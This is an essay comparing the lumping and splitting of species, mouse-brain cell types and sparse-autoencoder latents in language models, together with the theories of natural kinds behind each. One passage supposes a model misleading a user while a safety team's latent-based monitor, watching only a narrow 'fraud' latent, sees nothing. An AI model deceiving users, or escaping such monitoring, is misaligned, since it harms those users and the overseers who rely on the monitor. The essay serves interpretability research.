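# Lumping and splitting in neuron types and species, and what they suggest for labelling features in neural networks

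## What neuroscientists, taxonomists and interpretability researchers sort

Lumpers prefer to classify things into a few broad categories and regard the differences within each as minor, while splitters regard the same differences as grounds for many narrower categories. Biologists have long disagreed over which to do, and the disagreement tends to return whenever someone sorts familiar material with a better instrument, because a finer method usually yields more groups. The extra groups may be kinds that nobody could see before or smaller pieces of kinds already known, and the number of groups alone is not enough to tell which.

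Taxonomists have to decide whether to lump or split species, and neuroscientists face the same question about types of brain cell. In the last few years, interpretability researchers have faced it too. They try to work out what an artificial neural network represents by breaking its internal activity into components and giving each one a short verbal label. When they repeat this with more components, one label can become several.

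The terms "lumping" and "splitting" come from Victorian natural history. Branch's *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?* traces them to 1845, when the naturalist Edward Newman urged botanists to discard "imaginary species" and declared that "hair-splitting" and "lumping" were both giving way to truth. Charles Darwin applied the words to taxonomists in a letter to the botanist J. D. Hooker of 1 August 1857: hair-splitters made many genera, species and varieties, and lumpers put diverse forms together as one.

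Taxonomists sort organisms, and their evidence has changed a good deal since Darwin. The neuroscientist Zeng, who compared species with cell types in a 2022 review, notes that the familiar criterion of whether two populations can interbreed has many exceptions and does not apply everywhere. Biologists can now compare whole genomes to build trees of relatedness for most groups. A tree shows which organisms are close relatives, but taxonomists still have to decide how deep a branching must be before the two sides get different names. A 2014 classification of the world's ferns has about 212 genera, and a 2016 classification has 319. Deciding how many species a set of organisms contains, and which organism belongs to which species, is called species delimitation.

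### Making a taxonomy of neurons

For about a century neuroscientists sorted neurons by shape and later by electrical behaviour, mostly one cell at a time. Today's large taxonomies are based on gene expression. Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but each cell copies only some of them into RNA, and sequencing machines can count these copies, or transcripts, in thousands of cells at once. *A layered standards framework for integrating single-cell and spatial omics data* (Ray, Miller and colleagues, 2026) states the working premise that cell types with different functions should differ in the genes they express.

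Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, applied the method to the whole mouse brain. They sliced the brains of 317 mice, cut out chosen regions, loosened the tissue with an enzyme, and drew it through finer and finer pipettes to separate the cells. A sequencing platform then tagged each cell's RNA with a barcode unique to that cell, which let the team trace every transcript back to its cell. The result was a table with a row for each of about 7 million cells, a column for each gene, and a count of that gene's transcripts in each entry.

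The analysts made choices before they grouped any cells. They removed cells with too few detected genes (fewer than 2,000 for most neurons) and readings that seemed to come from two cells stuck together, which left about 4 million cells in the final atlas. Isolation also damages some cells more than others, so a cluster can reflect what happened to the cells before sequencing. Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellum, were rare in the data and formed two clusters, one with a high gene count and one with a low gene count. The team removed the low-count cluster as poor-quality material.

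A table with thousands of columns is hard to group directly, so Yao and colleagues kept the genes whose counts varied most and applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated columns with fewer combined scores. They linked each cell to its nearest neighbours in this reduced space and weighted each link by how many neighbours the two cells shared. They then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. The team repeated these steps within each group, and again within the resulting subgroups, until none divided further.

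How soon that happens depends on a rule about genes. Two clusters stayed separate only if the genes that told them apart gave a total score above 150. No gene could add more than 20, so at least eight were needed. Each had to be active in at least 40 or 50 per cent of the cells in one cluster, depending on the sequencing chemistry, and much rarer in the other. The team later lowered the required score to 80 for astrocytes and their relatives, and for a few very mixed groups of hindbrain neurons, because a separate map of where cells sit in the brain showed variation that the first clusters had missed. The looser rule gave clusters with more distinct positions, which is a good reason to adopt it, but it also means that the word "cluster" marks a smaller difference in some parts of the atlas than in others.

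Yao and colleagues then grouped the clusters into a hierarchy, using only 534 genes for transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off. They had also tried all 8,460 genes that distinguish clusters, but preferred the smaller set because its groups agreed better with what biologists already knew about the location and lineage of cells. They ran the Leiden clustering algorithm at five resolution settings between 0.1 and 8. The 48 groups it gave at 0.2 were the first draft of the "classes", and the 240 it gave at 8 were the first draft of the "subclasses". The team then looked at the groups on plots and brain sections, moved borderline cases, and split or merged others by hand. They finished with 34 classes and 338 subclasses, so their judgement lumped at the upper level and split at the lower one. They also placed 1,201 supertypes between the subclasses and the 5,322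 clusters.

Researchers named the groups last. Each subclass is named after the brain region where most of its cells sit, the main neurotransmitter they release and sometimes one or two marker genes. Supertype names add a number to the subclass name, and cluster names add a second number. Neuroscientists who study the cortex also use shorter names of the same kind, such as Sst and Pvalb, which refer to genes, and L5 ET, which refers to a cortical layer and where the cells' long fibres go.

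Yao and colleagues tested the finished taxonomy by hiding a fifth of the cells at a time and assigning each hidden cell to the cluster whose average it most resembled. The median accuracy was 87 per cent for clusters and 98 per cent for subclasses. These figures are good, but the test uses the same kind of measurement that produced the groups. Assignments would also be fairly accurate for a continuum cut into segments, except near the cuts.

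Zeng, a senior member of the atlas team, had written a year earlier that transcriptomic clusters can in theory be subdivided without end, and that more cells give more clusters. She considers it an open question how far the clusters are true cell types, and points to neurons in the cortex that change gradually from one extreme to the other with no obvious gap. Ray and colleagues call the types such a pipeline produces "putative", and experts then check them against other kinds of data. The Transmitter's *Welcome to the second single-cell revolution* points out that there could be as many types as there are neurons, or only a handful, such as sensory neurons, interneurons and projection neurons. The pipeline has spread despite this uncertainty. *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia*, from December 2025, reports iterative clustering of 1.8 million cell nuclei from humans,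 macaques and marmosets. Researchers commonly call the resulting groups transcriptomic types, or t-types.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model processes text in small pieces, called tokens, and at each layer it produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. Interpretability researchers want to know what these numbers represent. Labelling them one at a time works poorly, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions standing for different features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this explanation at length.

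A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to take activations apart. An activation goes in, a few components out of a large set become active, and a reconstruction of the activation comes out. In symbols, for an activation h:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line turns h into a longer list z, with one entry for each component. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most entries can be exactly zero. The second line multiplies each column of D by the matching entry of z, then adds the results and a constant c to give the reconstruction ĥ. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as one such component, consisting of a rule for when it is active and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The paper reserves "feature" for a property of the model itself, which a latent may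 or may not capture.

Training adjusts U, b, D and c so as to make this quantity small on average over a large sample of activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_w)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is the sparsity penalty. No entry of z is negative, so the penalty grows with the number and strength of the active latents. The researcher chooses λ to set how much error to accept for a sparser description. The columns of D have length one because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D, without changing the reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation.

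The researcher also chooses the SAE's width w, which is its number of latents. Shi and colleagues survey SAEs with widths from a few thousand latents to 16 million. Nobody knows how many features a trained model has, so the researcher can't know the right width in advance. The seed is the random starting point of training, and two runs can share their data, width and penalty but differ in the seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that some latents reliably reappear in a new run while others do not.

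The Leiden algorithm puts each cell in one cluster, whereas an SAE represents an activation as a sum of several latents. A sentence about a frightened dog might activate one latent for dogs and another for fear. Unlike the eight-gene rule, the SAE's objective does not require two latents to differ by some minimum amount, and training will favour a finer division wherever that lowers the error or the penalty.

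Interpretability researchers often report two ways in which latents fail to match features one-to-one. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a small SAE. In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because another latent covers that word.

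### From a latent to a label

After training, a latent is identified only by a number. To write a feature label, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record where the latent is active, and collect the passages where it is most active. A person or, far more often now, a language model then reads those passages and writes a phrase describing what they have in common.

The details of the labelling procedure affect the resulting phrase. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the labelling model the five passages that activate the latent most strongly, plus others drawn at random from the places where the latent is active. The random passages are included because the top ones often resemble each other so closely that the model describes their wording and misses the more general pattern. The model also sees the ten output tokens that the latent makes most likely and the ten it makes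 least likely. It must rate its confidence as high, medium or low, and it may answer "Uninterpretable". *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a cheaper procedure with more examples, in which GPT-4.1 saw 40 top passages for each latent. Labelling and scoring 540 latents cost about $50, of which $45 went on the scoring.

Scoring means checking a label against passages the labeller did not see. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) lists the common methods. In simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the latent will respond to each token. In detection, it predicts only whether a passage activates the latent, and in fuzzing, it predicts whether a highlighted token does. These methods measure how well the label predicts the latent's activity. They do not test whether the latent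 is the right unit, because an SAE that splits one concept into ten latents can still have an accurate label for each.

Plausible labels can also be easy to find. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an earlier language model. Annotators looked at the sentences that scored highest along 25 of the model's own coordinates and found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets. They also found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets for 33 random directions, but in only 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The samples are small and the coordinates were not SAE latents, but the result is a reason for caution about labels based only on top-scoring examples.

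Such errors matter more for some labels than for others. When a neuron type is named after a gene, readers are unlikely to infer much beyond that gene. Labels for latents are ordinary words, and some, like "deception" or "fear", describe what goes on in a mind. The labelling procedure shows that a "fear" latent tends to be active on text that a labeller would sum up with that word, which could include horror stories, articles about phobias and messages from a frightened user. Someone who learns that the latent was active while a chatbot wrote its answer may take this as evidence that the chatbot was afraid, a conclusion the procedure does not support. The procedure also doesn't show whether the model uses the latent's direction. To find that out, researchers have to change it and measure the effect on the output.

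How finely the SAE splits features also matters here. Suppose a narrow SAE has a single "deception" latent, while a wider one has separate latents for villains in fiction and for financial fraud. A safety team that watched only the fraud latent could see no activity while the model misled a user about something else, and readers of the team's report would wrongly conclude that deception was absent.

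The parts of the three procedures correspond roughly as follows.

| | Neurons | Species | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item sorted | Single cells | Organisms | A model's activations on pieces of text |
| Measurement | Transcript counts for each gene | Body traits, interbreeding, DNA | The numbers in the activation at one layer |
| Grouping method | Repeated clustering, then revision by hand | Trees of relatedness and expert judgement | Training to reconstruct activations from few latents |
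| Setting that controls fineness | Clustering resolution; number of genes that must differ | Amount of difference required for a new name | Width; weight of the sparsity penalty |
| Name | Region, neurotransmitter, marker gene, number | Two-part Latin name | Short description in words, usually by a language model |

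## Arguments about what makes a category natural

A clustering algorithm returns clusters from almost any data, and an SAE returns latents, so neither result shows by itself that the groups are natural. Whether they are depends on what makes a category natural. Philosophers and biologists have given five main answers to that question, mostly in debates about species.

### Five positions

Essentialists hold that the members of a natural category share an essence, which is a property that all of them have, that nothing else has, and that explains their other properties. Chemical elements are the usual example. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, and the number of protons explains how gold behaves. But species evolve, and their members vary at any one time, so biologists doubt that any fixed set of traits belongs to all and only the members of a species. An essentialist can reply that the essence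 of a cell type may lie deeper than its visible traits. *Do Single-cell Experiments Challenge the Concept of Cell Type?* (Gross, 2023) suggests that immunologists once took roughly this view, when they identified each type of blood cell with a particular set of proteins on its surface. Later experiments undermined this theory. Researchers turned mature cells back into stem-like cells, which showed that a cell's identity is less permanent than the theory required, and single-cell sequencing revealed graded differences where the theory implied that genes would be simply on or off.

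In the 1960s and 1970s, a school of taxonomists called the pheneticists proposed to classify organisms without appealing to hidden essences or evolutionary theory. They recorded as many traits as they could, calculated the overall similarity between organisms, and used an algorithm to form the groups. Clustering cells by their transcripts works in much the same way. But the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1972 that any two things share indefinitely many properties, so their similarity depends on which properties one counts and how one weights them. Pheneticists hoped that similarity would stabilise as they measured more traits. With thousands of measurements, however, the distances between items tend to become nearly equal and so less informative. Overall similarity can also separate things that belong together, such as a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes. Tim Lewens, a philosopher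 who defends a modest pheneticism, replies that taxonomists can restrict themselves to biologically relevant properties and treat the result as a general-purpose classification for specialists to refine. Gross accepts that this position may be respectable, but points out that it is no longer free of theory.

The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull drew a more radical conclusion from evolution. They argued that a species is a single individual spread over space and time, with organisms as its parts, as Doyle (2022) explains in *Cell types as species*. Organisms can belong to one species without sharing any particular trait, just as a liver and a brain belong to one animal without resembling each other. Descent unites them, so a perfect copy of a tiger that evolved on another planet would not be a tiger, although a pheneticist would have to classify it as one. Most systematists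 now accept some version of this view, but it is hard to apply to cells. The philosopher Matthew Slater objects that the cells of one type do not form a connected lineage as the members of a species do, since each animal grows its own tree of cells from a fertilised egg. Doyle thinks this is less of a problem within a single animal, but even there, different lineages can produce cells that do the same job, as happens when blood forms.

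Hull wondered whether the choice between kinds and individuals was too crude. Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters offers a position between the two. In this theory, some mechanism causes the members of a cluster to share most of a set of properties, though no single property is essential. For a species, the mechanism might be the exchange of genes among its members. Slater thinks that a variant of the theory suits cell types best. The theory's weak point is the word "mechanism", because gene regulation keeps together the properties of all neurons and also those of each small group of neurons, so a lumper and a splitter can both point to a mechanism. A defender can answer that the theory at least makes the dispute factual. If two proposed types turn out to have the same regulatory machinery, the case for splitting them fails, and more clustering would not have settled the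 question.

Nominalists think that the groups are only useful conventions. Some taxonomists hold that lineages are real but species are arbitrary, and some cell biologists say much the same about cell types. An arbitrary grouping can still predict things that were not used to define it. If someone sorted people into five bands of height, the bands would predict weight quite well, although their boundaries are arbitrary. This weakens the obvious objection to nominalism, which is that groups biologists form from one kind of measurement often predict others. Successful prediction shows that the variation is real, but showing that a boundary is real requires further evidence, such as a gap in the data or a mechanism that keeps the two sides apart.

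### One concept and many criteria

Biologists had proposed more than 20 definitions of a species by the end of the 1990s, and two decades later the total was 34 by one count. The systematist Kevin de Queiroz argued that a species is a lineage that evolves separately from others. He treated reproductive isolation, appearance, ecological niche and genetic distinctness as criteria for deciding whether two lineages have separated, so in his view many of the definitions are not rival accounts of what a species is.

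Suppose a river divides a population of beetles. The two halves might first come to look different, then feed on different plants, and only much later lose the ability to interbreed. A taxonomist who goes by appearance would count two species early on, while one who requires reproductive isolation would count one until the halves could no longer interbreed. De Queiroz calls the period from the first of these changes to the last a "gray zone". Taxonomists all agree that there is one species before this period and two after it. In other groups of animals the changes may come in a different order, so no criterion is the strictest in every group.

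Two taxonomists can therefore report different numbers while agreeing on every fact about the beetles. Practical convenience also influences which groups taxonomists name. The spring beauty, a North American wildflower, includes several lineages that differ in chemistry, chromosomes and geographical range. The lineages look alike, and botanists have not formally named them.

Doyle, a plant systematist, asks whether cell types have a gray zone of their own. Neuroscientists can distinguish groups of neurons by shape, electrical behaviour, location, gene expression, proteins or DNA packing, and two groups may differ in some of these respects but not others. One researcher would then report two types and another a single type in two states. Doyle also notes that cells differ from species in important ways. The cells of one body have nearly identical genomes, while different species do not. A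 stem cell can in theory give rise to any mature cell type, but a lineage of organisms cannot suddenly produce a member of a distant branch.

De Queiroz's scheme also requires a concept of the category that the criteria are used to identify, and neuroscientists have not agreed on one for neuron types. Zeng and Joshua Sanes defined a neuron type as a population of neurons with uniform properties that differ from those of other neurons. This definition is practical, but it does not specify which properties count or how uniform they must be. Detlev Arendt and colleagues instead defined a cell type as a set of cells that change together in evolution, partly independently of other cells. They attributed this joint evolution to a "core regulatory complex", a group of proteins that switches on the genes characteristic of the type and keeps them on. Besides marking the type, such a complex would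 produce the traits by which researchers recognise it. This makes it an obvious candidate for the mechanism that holds a property cluster together, although biologists have yet to identify the complex for most types.

Even when biologists know the complex, they might not be able to tell how many types there are. Doyle gives the example of a complex of three proteins. If a developing cell assembles it in one step, the two types will divide cleanly. If the cell adds the proteins one at a time in a fixed order, each stage could count as a type. If the order varies from cell to cell, the result will look more like a continuum. Doyle is still more hopeful about cells than about species, because biologists can sample cells at every stage from stem cell to maturity, whereas a taxonomist usually sees a lineage at one moment and has only scattered fossils of its past.

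### Whether clustering can do without theory

Neuroscientists sometimes present single-cell sequencing as a way to avoid these disputes. Zeng, for example, has called for comprehensive and unbiased measurements followed by data-driven clustering. Gross quotes her and several others who make similar claims, but argues that no classification of cells can be free of theory. He counts any prior assumption about biological processes and mechanisms as theory.

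Gross bases his case partly on Goodman's point about similarity and partly on what biologists do. They have several methods for reducing the data's dimensions and several for clustering it, and the results differ. Within one method they still have to choose the number of dimensions, a measure of distance and often the number of clusters. The common algorithm k-means, for instance, needs the number of clusters in advance and tends to find round ones, so using it means assuming that discrete groups exist and have a particular shape. An analyst can automate such choices, but must then decide what the automatic procedure should optimise. Gross puts most weight on validation, because two of its practices would make no sense if the clusters defined the types. Researchers judge a clustering method by whether it recovers cell types that they already accept, and they usually want evidence of a distinct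 function before they accept a new one.

Yao and colleagues' atlas of the mouse brain is a good test of how much theory classifying cells requires, because they reported their choices in detail. Some choices of this sort require a goal, such as accurate prediction, but no assumptions about how cells work. For example, an analyst can set the number of dimensions by hiding part of the data and seeing which number gives the best predictions of it, and can handle a random algorithm by running it many times.

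Other choices do depend on biology. Discarding the low-count Purkinje cells required a view about how damage affects a cell's transcripts, and selecting transcription factors for the upper levels relied on what biologists already knew about location and lineage.

Deciding how much two clusters must differ to count as separate types requires a purpose as well as a theory. No fact about cells makes a threshold of 150 correct and 80 incorrect. The looser rule for astrocytes suits an atlas meant to show where cells are, but someone who wanted a short list of types to compare between mice and humans might have kept the stricter rule.

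Gross is right, then, that clustering cannot define cell types by itself, but clusters can still do more than repeat what biologists assumed. A method tuned on well-known cells can give surprising results in unfamiliar tissue, and Gross accepts that such methods may reveal new types or correct old labels. It seems more useful to ask whether different defensible choices of method lead to the same groups. Often the groups match only in part. In a comparison of pipelines that Gross reproduces, some groups that one method separated clearly were mixed or overlapping in another.

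### What interpretability researchers mean by a feature

SAEs raised a similar hope, that an algorithm could find a network's features without anyone first deciding what they were. Here the limits are partly mathematical. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that no method can recover the variables behind unlabelled data without further assumptions. For an SAE, the main assumption is sparsity.

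Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and had doubts about each. A feature might be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". It might be a property that humans understand, but that would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model discovered before chemists did. Or it might be a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They wrote with this last definition in mind, though they admitted it was slightly circular. It is the closest of the three to a theory of natural kinds, because it assumes that different large networks would devote neurons to the same properties.

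Papers from the past two years define "feature" in different ways. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of an SAE, so an SAE finds features by definition. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of a representation a feature and leave its meaning to be determined by further evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, instead define a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, a position they describe as close to nominalism. Under this definition, the inputs that activate a latent form a concept, even if they consist of all tigers and all cars and no language has a word for the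 combination.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) argues that definitions in interpretability generally lack mathematical precision. Deep learning theorists do define feature learning precisely. Roughly, a network learns features when training changes how much a small update on one input would affect the output for another. However, this definition doesn't identify individual features for researchers to label.

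The definitions matter for lumping and splitting because they lead to different conclusions about the same result. The right-hand column shows what each definition implies when a wider SAE has two narrow latents in place of one general latent.

| Definition of a feature (or concept) | Source | Verdict on the split |
|---|---|---|
| A property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron | Elhage and colleagues | The narrow latents capture features only if larger networks would separate them too |
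| Any subspace of the representation | Joshi and colleagues | The general direction and both narrow ones all count |
| A structure that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression | Barez and colleagues | Each latent counts if it passes both tests |
| A set of inputs (concept) | Zhang and colleagues | Each latent already has its own concept; people may lack a name for it |

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think part of the trouble is that "feature" can mean two things. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal signal (such as a direction in the activations), from its content, which is what the signal represents (such as the Golden Gate Bridge). When one latent becomes two, researchers may have found a second vehicle for the same content, or two contents that the model distinguishes.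 A feature label describes only the content, and a single word may be the wrong form for it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some units may correspond to whole propositions, in which case "the user is lying" could be a better label than "deception".

Zhang and colleagues prove that splitting also has a geometric limit in SAEs with ReLU. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that activate several latents together form a convex region, one with no dents or holes. Such a group of latents can pick out a concept exactly only if no other input lies within the smallest convex region that contains all of the concept's examples. If one does, adding more latents to the group will not isolate the concept. This problem is likely when researchers want to separate a special case from the rest of a broader concept.

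De Queiroz's distinction between a concept and its criteria brings some order to these disagreements. Shi and colleagues list six claims that researchers make about features, each of which needs its own evidence:

- some decoder can detect the feature in the activations;
- a stated type of decoder can read its value accurately;
- researchers have recovered its direction;
- the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation;
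- changing the feature changes the output in the way they claim;
- an account in terms of features predicts results that they did not use to build it.

A candidate can meet some of these criteria and fail others, much like a pair of beetle populations in the gray zone.

One of their examples shows how two criteria can give different counts. Suppose that a network stores two independent features, each equal to 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0, in a single number:

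h = f₁ − f₂

A decoder that reads positive values of h as the first feature and negative values as the second makes a mistake only when both features are present, because they cancel out. It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 per cent when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers half, however small p is. A researcher who requires 90 per cent recovery will therefore count two features with this decoder and none with the linear one, although the network is the same.

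The criteria for species are all signs of one process, the separation of lineages. Nobody has shown that the six claims about features are signs of one underlying thing, and Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists can describe a neuron as firing or describe the ion channels that open and close inside it, and neither description is more real than the other. Coarse and fine latents might likewise serve different purposes, in which case feature splitting would not be an anomaly. But biologists know how the opening of ion channels makes a neuron fire. For latents, someone would have to show that the narrow ones are parts of the general one they seem to replace. Without that evidence, two SAEs may be rival descriptions of the same network.

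### What could hold a feature together

If a feature is a homeostatic property cluster, some mechanism has to connect the kind of text that activates it, its direction in the activations, and its effect on the output. The connection may lie in the text. Words like "invoice", "auditor" and "forged" tend to occur together, so a latent for fraud could reflect a regularity in the world without showing that the model treats fraud as a unit.

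The connection could also come from the SAE's training, which fits each latent's activation rule and direction to each other and would do so even if the model didn't use that direction. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on such an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches something in the model.

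The model's own weights are the best candidate for a counterpart to the core regulatory complex, which marks a cell type and produces its traits. Earlier layers might add a direction to the activation when the text contains signs of fraud, and later layers might respond to that direction. Training would tend to keep the two matched, since a direction that has no effect on later layers cannot reduce the model's errors. The comparison is rough because regulatory proteins maintain a cell's identity throughout its life, while a model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

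If such mechanisms were common and simple, the latents most selective for a concept should usually influence related behaviour the most. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the most selective latents were not the most influential. Switching latents off changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, but each latent contributed little. The latents that the researchers had interpreted explained only a third of the variance in the activations. One experiment cannot settle this for all models, but these results suggest that the properties cluster rather weakly.

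A mechanism might also differ from one context to another. *Semantic Sections* (2026) questions the usual assumption that a feature is the same object everywhere. If a model used different mechanisms for fraud in business emails and fraud in novels, one label would cover both, and the splitter would have the better case. A label could also cover too little. Barez and colleagues warn that finding one direction that controls whether a model refuses a request does not rule out other structures that also affect refusal, and a label for that direction would leave out any such structures.

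### One type per cell, many latents per input

Most cell taxonomies place each cell in one type at each level, while a passage of text usually activates many latents. Biologists have a method closer to an SAE, called matrix factorization. Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, used it to look for gene programs, which are sets of genes that a cell switches on together. They described the gene expression x of each cell as a weighted sum:

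x ≈ u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + … + u_K g_K

Each g is a program, with a level for every gene, and each u is how much the cell uses that program. Clustering is the special case in which one u is 1 and the others are 0. An SAE's reconstruction, ĥ = Dz + c, has the same general form, with the columns of D as the programs and the entries of z as the usages.

Kotliar and colleagues distinguished identity programs, which characterise a single cell type, from activity programs such as cell division, which can run in cells of many types. Clustering tends to mix the two because it gives all the cells in a cluster the same profile. In simulated data, factorization found 61 per cent of the genes in an activity program at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent. Clustering found slightly fewer, 56 per cent, but it used the true cell types and activities, which no real analyst would know.

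They then analysed 52,600 cells from human brain organoids, which are brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory. They found 31 programs and classified 28 as identity programs and three as activity programs. Most cells relied heavily on only one program, so the cells still divided fairly well into types under the new method. The Transmitter's *Where do cell states end and cell types begin?* describes another use of the method, on the visual cortex of mice in darkness and in light, which found activity programs both within and across cell-identity clusters.

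Lumping and splitting also occur in factorization. When Kotliar and colleagues ran it 200 times on the same simulated data, the results varied, and runs often split one true program into several components or merged several programs into one. They discarded the outlying components, clustered the rest across all the runs, and took the median of each cluster. Researchers also have to choose K, the number of programs. A study of lung tumours, *Single-cell lineage tracing in tumor organoids identifies expansion states*, tried values from 4 to 12 and chose 5, partly because it scored best for separation and partly because the programs were easy to interpret biologically. Gross's argument therefore applies to factorization as well as clustering.

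SAEs differ from clustering more than this method does. Kotliar and colleagues used far fewer programs than genes, whereas dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, assumes more features than dimensions (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026). The same activation can therefore be written as a sum in many ways, and SAEs rely on sparsity to select one. Treating the data as a sum is also easier to justify for cells, because a cell that is dividing while it does its usual work contains transcripts from both activities. The idea that an activation is a sum of features is a hypothesis, though Elhage and colleagues give several reasons to expect it.

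These differences weaken parts of the biological precedent. Gaps between groups matter much less for latents. A continuum between two proposed neuron types is a reason to lump them, but two latents can be active on the same text and still represent different features. Counts are also harder to interpret. When someone splits a cluster, the new clusters contain exactly the cells of the old one. By contrast, narrow latents may leave some cases of a general latent uncovered, or the general latent may survive beside them with exceptions, as in absorption.

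Arguments from descent apply least well to neural networks. Two sister species diverged from a common ancestor, and the gray zone is a stage in that process. Researchers usually train a narrow SAE and a wide one separately, so although the word "splitting" suggests otherwise, the latents of the second do not descend from those of the first. Ghiselin and Hull's view that species are individuals, each a single lineage, is of little help for the same reason. Anyone who expects to find the same feature in two separately trained models has to think of features as defined by their properties, like gold, rather than by their ancestry, like tigers.

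The arguments about theory and criteria still apply when an item can belong to more than one group. Someone has to choose the number of components, different criteria can give different counts, and a claim that a latent marks a natural category needs a mechanism or independent evidence. The closest precedent, matrix factorization of single-cell data, is much newer than the taxonomists' debate about lumping, which was under way by 1845. In 2019, Kotliar and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested how accurately matrix factorization recovers both identity and activity programs from single cells.

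## Simulations in which the right categories are known

Kotliar and colleagues measured the accuracy of matrix factorization on simulated cells. They chose the gene programs, generated transcript counts from them, and then checked which programs the method returned. Real cells don't allow this check because their true programs aren't known. In a simulation, the researcher knows which boundaries went into the data, so any further boundary in the results must come from the method or from chance.

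Taxonomists have argued a good deal over such tests because a 2017 test cast doubt on the leading way of counting species from DNA.

### Species and populations

The method is based on a model called the multispecies coalescent. *Multispecies coalescent and its applications to infer species phylogenies* (Jiao, Flouri and Yang, 2021) describes it as an extension of a model of gene ancestry in a single population. If we trace one copy of a gene from each of two beetles in a freely mating population back from offspring to parent, the two lines eventually reach the same ancestral copy, where geneticists say that they coalesce. In a population of N breeding animals, this takes 2N generations on average, though the time varies widely from gene to gene.

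Now suppose that a river divided the population 50,000 generations ago and no beetle has crossed it since. Two copies from the same bank may coalesce at any time, but copies from opposite banks cannot coalesce within the last 50,000 generations, because their ancestors lived apart. Mutations build up, so the number of differences between two copies shows roughly how long ago they coalesced. If a biologist compares many genes and finds no recent common ancestors for copies from opposite banks, a split explains the pattern.

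A program called BPP makes this comparison statistically. It calculates how well the DNA fits a model with one population and a model with two populations that stopped interbreeding at some date, and gives each model a probability. Both models assume random mating within a population, and the second assumes that no genes cross after the split. Neither model has a separate term for speciation. Biologists who use BPP to delimit species count each population it finds as a species.

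Jeet Sukumaran and Lacey Knowles of the University of Michigan tested that last step in 2017. In their simulations, populations split as in the river example, and each new population began as an "incipient" species that might later die out, merge back into its parent or become a full species. Many populations had not become full species by the end, so one species could consist of several separate populations. They then generated DNA for all the populations and analysed it with BPP. According to The Molecular Ecologist's *False detection of "true" species under the multi-species coalescent model* (2017), they ran some simulations for a fixed time and others until five species had formed. BPP counted the populations correctly, but its estimates of the number of species were never too low and could be five to 13 times too high.

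Sukumaran and Knowles concluded that the method finds the structure of populations, which may not be separate species. Knowles said in the University of Michigan's *genomic tools for species discovery inflate estimates of species* that the approach had seemed attractive because it was fast and needed no taxonomic expertise. In Science News' *Number of species depends how you count them*, she recommended no longer using genetic data alone to draw lines between species.

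Bruce Rannala and Ziheng Yang, who created BPP, co-wrote a reply, *The Spectre of Too Many Species* (Leaché, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). It confirmed the overcounting but argued that no program could have passed the test. In the simulation, populations became full species at random along the branches of the population tree, and the step that generated the DNA ignored these conversions. Suppose two populations separated t units of time ago and each converts at a rate σ. They still belong to one species if neither has converted, and the probability of this is e^(−2σt). If t is 20, the probability is 67 per cent when σ is 0.01 and 2 per cent when σ is 0.1, but the DNA would look the same in both cases.

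They also thought the simulated speciation was unrealistic. A simulated population becomes a new species in a single generation, and this can happen fewer than ten generations before the present. Taxonomists would not recognise such a species, because they judge by differences that have had time to build up. Leaché and colleagues suggested simulating a trait that drifts as populations diverge, and counting two populations as different species once their trait values differ by more than some threshold.

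Their reply shows that BPP does not have a statistical fault, but it also supports the 2017 study's practical conclusion. If the DNA does not show whether speciation has occurred, a biologist has to use something other than DNA to distinguish species from populations.

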